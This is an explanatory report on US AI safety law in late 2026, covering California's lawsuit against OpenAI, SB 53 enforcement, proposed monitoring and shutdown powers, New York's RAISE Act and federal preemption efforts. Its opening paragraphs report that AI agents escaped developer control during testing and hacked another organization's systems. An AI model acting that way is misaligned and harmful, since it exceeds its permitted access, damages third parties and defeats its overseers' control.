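California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office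 (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum penalty for a single SB 53 violation. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by misleading statement. The more important demands are for a court order changing OpenAI's practices and the surrender of profits, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53.

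Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted part of this problem. It argued that the law offered no systematic way to check whether companies kept their commitments, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a good objection, and it would also have applied to the BIS proposal, since BIS did not plan inspections. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more favorable and describe SB 53 as a critical first step that generates evidence for later policy, but they still want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to get enough information about serious incidents.

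#### Proposals to expand the law

OpenAI now also wants California to strengthen its law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company is asking for mandatory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, to catch conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a wider definition of reportable incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations he released on 18 November would require independent testing during training as well as before deployment, and would let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters'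 *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours to report critical incidents, whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees, and developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This disclosure would be closer to the federal reports than anything in SB 53, but it would not reveal the location of a cluster or the date of a planned run.

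The panel also suggested that state officials, rather than companies, might assign auditors. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests models, had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. Illinois may face this problem in 2028, because its law requires each developer to hire its own auditor.

Newsom had already signed two auditing bills in 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Neither requires developers covered by SB 53 to undergo a yearly audit. Starting on 7 December, California legislators could introduce bills based on the new recommendations.

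Developers that already comply with SB 53 can publish the same framework and transparency reports under New York's law, but they need to prepare more for its shorter incident deadline. A company that discovers an incident on a Friday evening must report it to New York by Monday evening, so it needs staff on call who can recognize one. New York's office can also write regulations, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* warns that parts of the act differ markedly from California's law.

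### The federal effort to displace state laws

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a conflicting state law. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant program.

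An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument immediately, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A court would still need a federal statute or a constitutional rule that conflicts with the state law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

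Litigation has not settled the question. The Justice Department and xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act, but before any court ruled, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices. Colorado's act dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so a ruling might have had little bearing on laws about catastrophic risk.

Political pressure was more effective in Utah. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill that used the 10^26 threshold and required public safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. In February, the administration wrote to the state senate's majority leader to oppose it "categorically", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but died in the Senate.

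#### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, prepared a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers only developers training models above 10^26 operations. Section 9(b), as Broadband Breakfast describes it, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. If it applied to the three existing laws, it would remove most of their main duties but might leave the whistleblower protections, which the section does not list.

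On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn the bill into a federal "floor", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan might proceed without him.

A federal floor would be hard to apply to whole laws. New York requires faster incident reports than California but has no new whistleblower protections, so neither law is more protective in every respect. Comparing one duty at a time would work better. For example, a 72-hour federal deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15-day deadline without affecting the rest of SB 53.

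#### The arguments for and against preemption

Technology companies want one set of rules. At a December panel, Matt Schruers, president of the trade group CCIA, argued that conflicting requirements and definitions burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But that figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

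These arguments are weak against the three frontier laws, which share definitions and impose their full duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer can meet every deadline by following the shortest one. Sending similar reports to agencies in three states is a nuisance, and it would get worse if twenty more states passed their own versions. That is a decent reason for Congress to create a single place to file, which it could do without weakening the duties.

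Fiefia told the same panel that states can experiment while Congress does nothing, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, an awkward concession from a supporter of state frontier laws, which mainly address those risks. Butler gave a more consistent answer, that Congress should match the strongest state protections and courts could then resolve any direct conflicts.

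Under SB 53, Cal OES may let a developer comply with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent. The federal standard need not require any report to California. Congress could therefore reduce duplicate reporting without repealing the state law.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced the three laws. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, enough to pass a federal minimum standard in the House but not to override a Trump veto in either chamber.
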